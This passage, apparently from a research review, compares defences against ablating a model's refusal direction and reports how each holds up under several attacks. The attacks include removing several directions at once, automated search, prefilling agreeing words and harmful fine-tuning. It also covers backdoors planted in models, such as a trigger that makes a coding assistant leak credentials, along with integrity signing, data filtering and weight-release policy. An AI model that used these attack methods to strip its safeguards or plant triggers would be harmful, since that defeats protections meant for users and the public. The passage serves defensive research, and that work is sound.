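| 1 − over-refusal | 0.936 | 0.670 | 0.949 |
| MMLU | 0.783 | 0.663 | 0.782 |
| Composite | 0.865 | 0.419 | 0.470 |

For INSEP, the lowest behavioural score is 0.936 and MMLU is intact:

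(1 − 0.0754) × 0.936 × 1 = 0.865

With aliases, the lowest is 0.527, and the model has also lost some of its MMLU score:

(1 − 0.0632) × 0.527 × (0.663 / 0.782) = 0.419

The aliases would rank above INSEP on harm alone, but they rank below having no defence at all on the composite. Most of the drop in the composite comes from answers that are incoherent or don't address the question, since the score would still be only 0.49 without the loss on MMLU. The composite is also an average over three training runs that differed widely, with a standard error of about 0.20, so some versions of the alias defence must have worked much better than others.

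### Seven defences under the same attacks

Earlier studies had each tested a defence against few attacks and compared it with few other defences. Brugere and colleagues tested seven defences on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The defences were INSEP, ReFAT, ART, aliases, rerouting, LAT and Booster, which aims to protect against harmful fine-tuning. They trained each defence three times on each model.

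They used five attacks, four of which edit the parameters. The first is standard ablation, and the second adds a correction for the average activation on harmless prompts, like the one Marshall and colleagues proposed. The third removes several directions at once to test whether refusal depends on more than the main one. The fourth uses an automated search to test whether a defence holds when the attacker can try many edits. The fifth leaves the parameters alone and starts the response with words of agreement to test whether the model can still refuse.

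| Defence | Mean composite | Composite under the worst attack | Mean harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.799 | 0.741 | 0.083 |
| Rerouting | 0.563 | 0.323 | 0.308 |
| ART | 0.556 | 0.403 | 0.352 |
| LAT | 0.517 | 0.215 | 0.225 |
| Booster | 0.474 | 0.225 | 0.377 |
| None | 0.469 | 0.170 | 0.499 |
| ReFAT | 0.391 | 0.230 | 0.586 |
| Aliases | 0.378 | 0.326 | 0.162 |

The figures are averages over all eight models, except those for aliases, which the team could not apply to one model. INSEP had the highest mean composite on every model. Each of the other defences scored below the undefended model at least twice.

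The middle column shows each model's result under its most damaging attack, which is closer than the average to what a determined attacker would achieve. INSEP's composite fell by 7% and LAT's by 58%. LAT almost completely resisted the corrected version of ablation, with a mean harm of 0.043, but the automated search raised its mean harm to 0.506. A study that used only one of these attacks could have made LAT look excellent or nearly useless, depending on the attack.

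INSEP did not perform equally well on all models. On Mistral 7B, its harm scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.37 depending on the attack, and rerouting had a slightly higher composite score under the worst attack (0.581 against 0.559). On Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, INSEP raised over-refusal from 10% to 22%. The attack that removes several directions did the most damage to INSEP on four of the eight models. This makes sense, because INSEP makes requests overlap along one direction at a time.

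Removing the term that reduces separability from INSEP's training raised harm after standard ablation of Qwen2.5 7B from 0.052 to 0.381. Removing the term that preserves helpful answers lowered average harm, but the composite fell from 0.878 to 0.486 because the answers deteriorated. Reducing separability therefore seems to contribute to the protection, but it isn't enough on its own to produce a usable model.

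### How far to trust the comparison

INSEP's developers ran the comparison and chose the scoring formula. They also rebuilt ReFAT, ART and the alias defence from the published descriptions, because no public code was available. A defence may have performed poorly because it was badly rebuilt or run with unsuitable settings. The clearest case is ReFAT, whose developers reported a large improvement but whose rebuilt version left models more vulnerable on average than no defence. The comparison used the original developers' code for Rerouting, but its scores on Qwen2.5 7B were almost the same as the undefended model's, which suggests that the default settings had hardly changed the model.

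Brugere and colleagues partly addressed this problem by trying 100 settings for each of five defences on Qwen2.5 7B. The best composite scores they list rose to 0.763 for rerouting, 0.743 for aliases and 0.730 for ART, but ReFAT reached only 0.398. INSEP still scored higher with its default settings. The search doesn't rule out better versions of the competing defences on other models, because it covered only one model and each result comes from a single training run.

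Another limitation is that the attackers' prompts came largely from the same public collections as INSEP's training data, so the training had included requests like those used to estimate the direction. In a check on the one-billion-parameter Llama model, the attacker used a collection that had no part in the training. Harm was still only 0.033, compared with 0.489 without the defence. This is reassuring, but the check covered only standard ablation on one small model.

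Attackers in the study estimated a fresh direction from each defended model, but they didn't optimise a direction specifically to defeat INSEP, as Wollschläger and colleagues' method could. INSEP trains the model to hide the difference at one position in the prompt. In a limited test where the attacker could choose among five positions, worst-case harm in the small Llama model reached 0.328, compared with 0.795 without any defence. Training INSEP on all five positions reduced worst-case harm from 0.328 to 0.133. INSEP therefore helped even when trained on one position, but attackers could gain by using positions it hadn't been trained on. DDO's rise from 1.8% to 65% also shows how much a defence can weaken when attackers adapt to it.

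The quality measures seem to describe each defended model before the attack, so they don't show how good its answers are afterwards. The attacks favoured edits that had little effect on harmless output, but that doesn't ensure that the answers remain coherent. MMLU could also miss losses like those Young found on programming tests.

No independent test of INSEP seems to exist yet. Other teams' disagreements over ReFAT and rerouting are a reason to treat INSEP's lead as unsettled. Young also cites work showing that small changes to the attack can reverse claims about durable safeguards, as happened with TAR when the same team changed its set-up.

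### What happens when the attacker retrains the model

Fine-tuning can also remove refusal, and most of these defences do little to prevent it. Xie and colleagues and Muhamed and colleagues explicitly exclude fine-tuning attacks. Brugere and colleagues leave them out of their main comparison but report a small test on the one-billion-parameter Llama model. After brief harmful fine-tuning, the undefended model had a harm score of 0.727 and the INSEP model 0.717. The other defences scored between 0.705 and 0.790, with Booster, which is designed to resist such attacks, at 0.759.

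One reason they give for excluding fine-tuning is that these scores are too similar to distinguish between the defences. But the same result means that none of the seven gave this model much protection against an attacker who could retrain it. In Kuo and colleagues' experiments, TAR did make fine-tuning less successful, especially in combination with ART, but over 40% of harmful requests still succeeded. Kuo and colleagues attribute such failures to knowledge the model retains from pretraining, and argue that robust protection will require removing it.

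*Fool's Gold* (2026) instead assumes that the attacker will remove refusal, and trains the model so that most of its answers to hazardous requests are false once that happens. An ordinary attack success rate would count these answers as successful attacks, so researchers have to check the answers' accuracy to evaluate this defence. The defence's value also depends on whether attackers can tell that the answers are wrong.

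## How exposed are released models, and what protects them besides refusal?

Retraining defeats most defences built into a model's weights, so the model's safety depends largely on who can access its internals and on protections that work even when it doesn't refuse.

### Who can change a model's internals

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can change its internals, and so can the operator of a hosted model, whether that is the developer or another company running a downloaded model as a service. Users of a hosted model normally can't.

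Someone can also weaken refusal without changing the weights, by altering the software that runs a model and redistributing it with the model, as Zhang and colleagues point out in their toxicity-attenuation study. People who install the package may believe it is the original.

Refusal can also weaken by accident. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes a joint paper in which Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections without changing its performance on tasks. A company that tests only the adapted model's task performance could easily miss the change.

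The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) made the same distinction between prompts and internal access in its 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI tested how well the model resists jailbreak prompts, but cautioned that people who run the model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are.

### Whether newer models resist better

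Developers might be making refusal harder to remove with each release. Young tested this on five pairs of open-weight models, each made up of an older release and one from 9 to 23 months later. Young edited all ten models to remove refusal, then counted how many of 972 held-out harmful requests each one still refused, using WildGuard as the judge.

The table shows the newer model's refusal rate minus the older one's, in percentage points. The adjusted column subtracts the difference that existed before editing, using unrounded figures where Young reports them.

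| Pair | Before editing | After direction-based edits | Adjusted | After optimised edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, large | +13.1 | +10.7 | −2.4 | +34.4 |
| Gemma | +1.0 | +4.7 | +3.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo | +0.8 | +36.9 | +36.0 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small | +17.9 | −1.2 | −19.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen, small | +16.4 | +17.3 | +0.9 | +14.2 |

After direction-based edits, the newer releases' refusal rates ranged from 1 point below to 37 points above those of the older ones, but three of the newer models had also refused more requests before the edits. In the large Qwen pair, the newer model's lead shrank from 13.1 points to 10.7, so the edits removed slightly more of its refusal. In the Mistral pair, the newer model lost its entire lead. Only OLMo's newer release refused much more than the older one after the edits without having refused more before them.

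Chance also affects these figures, because the procedure that chooses an edit is partly random. Young repeated it for ten combinations of model and method in the small Qwen pair. The refusal rate changed by a median of 9.4 points between the two runs, and by 25.2 points at most. The 14.2-point increase after optimised edits disappeared in the second run.

To estimate the variation of a single run, Young used

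standard deviation = √(Σd² / 2n)

where d is the difference between two runs and n is the number of repeated combinations. The 2 is there because both runs contribute to each difference. The result is about 9.2 points. For the four larger pairs, each figure for direction-based edits compares two models and averages three methods, which gives a margin of error of roughly

1.96 × 9.2 × √(2/3) ≈ 15 points

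OLMo's 37-point increase is well outside this margin, while the changes in the other three larger pairs are within it. The small Qwen pair has a margin of about 13 points because it has four methods, so its 17-point increase is also outside its margin.

This calculation assumes that runs vary equally at every refusal rate. A model that refuses almost nothing has little room to vary, so Young also tried a second variance model, in which the standard deviation depends on the refusal rate p:

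standard deviation = 0.83 × p × (1 − p)

This gives 21 points when a model refuses half the requests, and only 4 when it refuses 5%. Several edited models have mid-range refusal rates, so the margins grow to about 27 points for OLMo and 21 for the small Qwen pair. OLMo's increase still exceeds its margin but the small Qwen pair's no longer does, so only OLMo's increase held under both models of the variance.

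The repeated runs fit both variance models about equally well. They used only small language models, so larger ones may vary more or less. With the second variance model, even OLMo's increase fails if the true variation is at the upper limit of Young's estimate. Gemma's increase came entirely from 200 requests about malicious code, where the newer model kept 49.3 points more refusal. On the other 772 requests, it kept 6.8 points less.

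OLMo's resistance is also specific to one kind of edit. The optimised edits, which don't depend on an estimated refusal direction, reduced the newer model's refusal rate from 84.1% to 10.8%. A version that someone else had already published had a refusal rate of 0.7%, and its average score on capability tests had changed by less than a point. An attacker can choose the edit that works best, so resistance to one kind offers little protection.

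### Checks on what goes in and comes out

A developer can add a classifier that reads requests or responses and intervenes when it detects something dangerous. Because the classifier is separate from the model, it can stop a harmful answer the model would have given.

Anthropic uses such classifiers with Claude Fable 5, a hosted model from 2026. According to Bansal's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards*, they send suspicious requests about cyberattacks or biology to a weaker model, while vetted defenders get the full abilities through a twin model called Mythos 5. An external bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours found no universal jailbreak (a single technique that works across many requests), but this doesn't rule out narrower failures. The classifiers also flag some harmless requests because Anthropic tuned them cautiously, although the reported rate of switching to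 the weaker model is below 5%.

Operators can also watch for misuse over many requests and respond to it. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising reporting by MIT Technology Review, notes that Anthropic can shut down accounts, whereas nobody can revoke access to a downloaded model. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) also contrasts account bans with the lack of oversight of downloaded copies.

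These protections end for practical purposes when the weights become public. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says the developer then permanently loses the ability to detect and disrupt misuse, improve safeguards as people find weaknesses, control who has access, and withdraw the model. A company that runs an open-weight model can install its own filters and monitoring, and Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to work out which controls they need. These controls protect the company's customers, but someone who runs the model to get harmful answers won't install them.

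### Checking that a model is the original

Integrity checks detect tampering between the developer and the recipient. The developer computes a short fingerprint of the model's files and signs it with a secret key. The recipient recomputes the fingerprint from the download and verifies the signature with the developer's public key. Changing even one parameter changes the fingerprint, so the check will fail if someone has ablated the refusal direction since the developer signed the files.

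Testing a model's behaviour is a poor substitute for checking where it came from. Help Net Security describes an experiment in which the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. When the model encountered a trigger while working as a coding assistant, it handed over a project's passwords and keys. Tests that didn't include the trigger would not reveal the backdoor. In a separate experiment, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. Microsoft and NVIDIA therefore advise companies to establish where a model came from before they test how it behaves, and to record any model without a signature as an open risk.

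Signing only the weights doesn't protect the software around them, so the signature has to cover that software too. In the scenario Zhang and colleagues describe, the weights are intact and would pass the check, even though the model no longer refuses reliably. A valid signature also doesn't show that the original model is trustworthy. Researchers at F5 Labs, a security research group, point out that developers of open-weight models mostly don't disclose their training data, so outsiders can't verify what the models were trained on.

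Integrity checks still work after a model's weights are released, and they matter more then because many altered copies circulate. But they protect only people who want the original model, and don't stop anyone from downloading it and removing its refusals.

### Removing hazardous material from the training data

Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. If pretraining supplies knowledge and refusal training only restricts access to it, a model that never learned the dangerous material should have less harmful information to output when its refusals are gone.

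In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, about 8 to 9% of the total. A milder version used a classifier in the last stage of training to keep flagged documents judged harmless. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

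The team measured the effect with expert-written biology questions that serve as a harmless stand-in for dangerous information. The filtered models scored much lower on these questions than an unfiltered one, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on scientific text about the same subjects. The effect of filtering lasted through up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, whereas earlier work had undone other safeguards within several hundred steps.

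Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text also did not fill the gaps in the filtered models' knowledge, but it quickly undid representation rerouting, the defence that disrupts activations leading to harmful text. This matters for open-weight models because companies routinely retrain them for innocent reasons.

Filtering has two main weaknesses. The first is that a model can use information it never learned if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions with the help of a language model and tested the models with and without a passage containing each answer. Filtered models answered well when given the passage. Adding rerouting prevented this, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage. They note that people who can find the passage could read it themselves, so the model may not help them much. Highly capable models may help more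 if they can combine many documents better than their users can.

The other weakness is that 10,000 steps isn't much training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect suitable training text to be the greater obstacle. The dataset for their experiment and its test questions reportedly cost more than $200,000 to make, and the dataset's content was fairly harmless. Dangerous material might be harder to assemble, but they didn't test how much of it an attacker would need.

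Of the protections discussed here that don't depend on refusal, filtering the training data is the only one that stays in every downloaded copy and also hinders a person who wants to misuse the model. It probably suits some hazards better than others. Few users need detailed knowledge about biological threats, but finding security flaws draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, so a filter strict enough to keep a model from finding them would probably also make it worse at programming. Some developers have said that they filter their data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had published precise details of what they removed or how well it worked.

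### What this means for releasing weights

One view is that methods such as ablation add little risk, because fine-tuning can already remove refusal from any open-weight model. Young makes a related argument for publishing most of the study's edited models, noting that other people had already published versions of nine of the ten originals with reduced refusal. Young claims only that comparable models are available, not that they are equally effective.

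This is a good argument about ablation, because when retraining is cheap, another way to remove refusal mainly saves an attacker some effort. But it compares two ways of misusing a model that is already public, so it can't show that publishing the weights carried little risk. It implies that developers should judge an open-weight release by what the model could do without its refusals.

Supporters of open release also make broader arguments. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that open models are not inherently more dangerous and that government restrictions are the greater risk because they would harm innovation and liberty. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, cited in *Media Monitor*, thinks the clearest argument for open release is preventing a mass concentration of power. AISI adds that some safety research requires access to weights,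 including work by its own Model Transparency team. Research on refusal directions also requires this access.

Open models can also help defenders. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* (2026) mentions that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts open models, in the summer of 2026. In the article, Philip Rathle of the software company Neo4j says that Hugging Face defended itself with open models because it couldn't get access to closed ones that were capable enough. Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation argues that people can fix flaws in open models because everyone can see them.

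Gilbert's argument works better for ordinary software than for model weights. A developer can release a safer version, but people who prefer the old one can keep it. The International AI Safety Report of 2025, which O'Brien and colleagues quote, says that nobody can roll back all copies of a model once its weights are available for download.

The main reply to the claim of small added risk is that the risk depends on how capable the model is, since an attacker who removes refusal from a weak model gets only a weak assistant. In 2025, Anthropic said that it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or make weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry. Both judgements were precautionary rather than based on demonstrated harm, and both concerned hosted models that their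 developers could monitor. O'Brien and colleagues, who cite these assessments, estimate that open-weight models are only six to twelve months behind closed ones. If that gap also applies to these abilities, similarly capable open-weight models that developers couldn't monitor would soon follow.

More recent evidence suggests that the gap is now smaller. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, was comparable overall to a closed model from six months earlier, and matched one from four months earlier in cyber capability. Its successor, GLM-5.3, came closer still, though some of the evidence for this comes from Z.ai's own measurements. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known security flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but trailed both on a test that involves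 developing ways to exploit such flaws. Z.ai had deliberately trained it on cyber tasks.

Anthropic argued in a September 2026 report that GLM-5.3 poses a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone can download and modify it. Its head of international business, Guillaume Princen, has said that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". Anthropic has a commercial interest in this view because it sells access to closed models that compete with open ones. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants the United States to develop more open models, and he also has a commercial interest because Nvidia sells the processors that run them. In July 2026, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Palantir and others signed an open letter defending open weights, but Anthropic did not.

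Microsoft and NVIDIA's joint paper is more moderate, arguing that a system's risk depends on the model, its use and the safeguards around it as well as on openness. That is reasonable advice for a company deciding whether to deploy a model, but it is less useful to a developer deciding whether to publish one, because the developer can't control how others will use it or which safeguards they will keep.

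Governments have few ways to intervene once a model's weights are published. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints. Developers have more options before publication. Baptista and Chen reported in August 2026 that Z.ai had delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by about two weeks to complete security assessments and strengthen its safeguards. Z.ai also planned to restrict the most sensitive cyber functions to verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said that to his knowledge no Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

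A delay gives defenders time to find and fix security flaws before everyone has the model. Restricting functions to verified users is harder with open weights, because Z.ai can enforce that rule on its own service but cannot verify people who run a downloaded copy.
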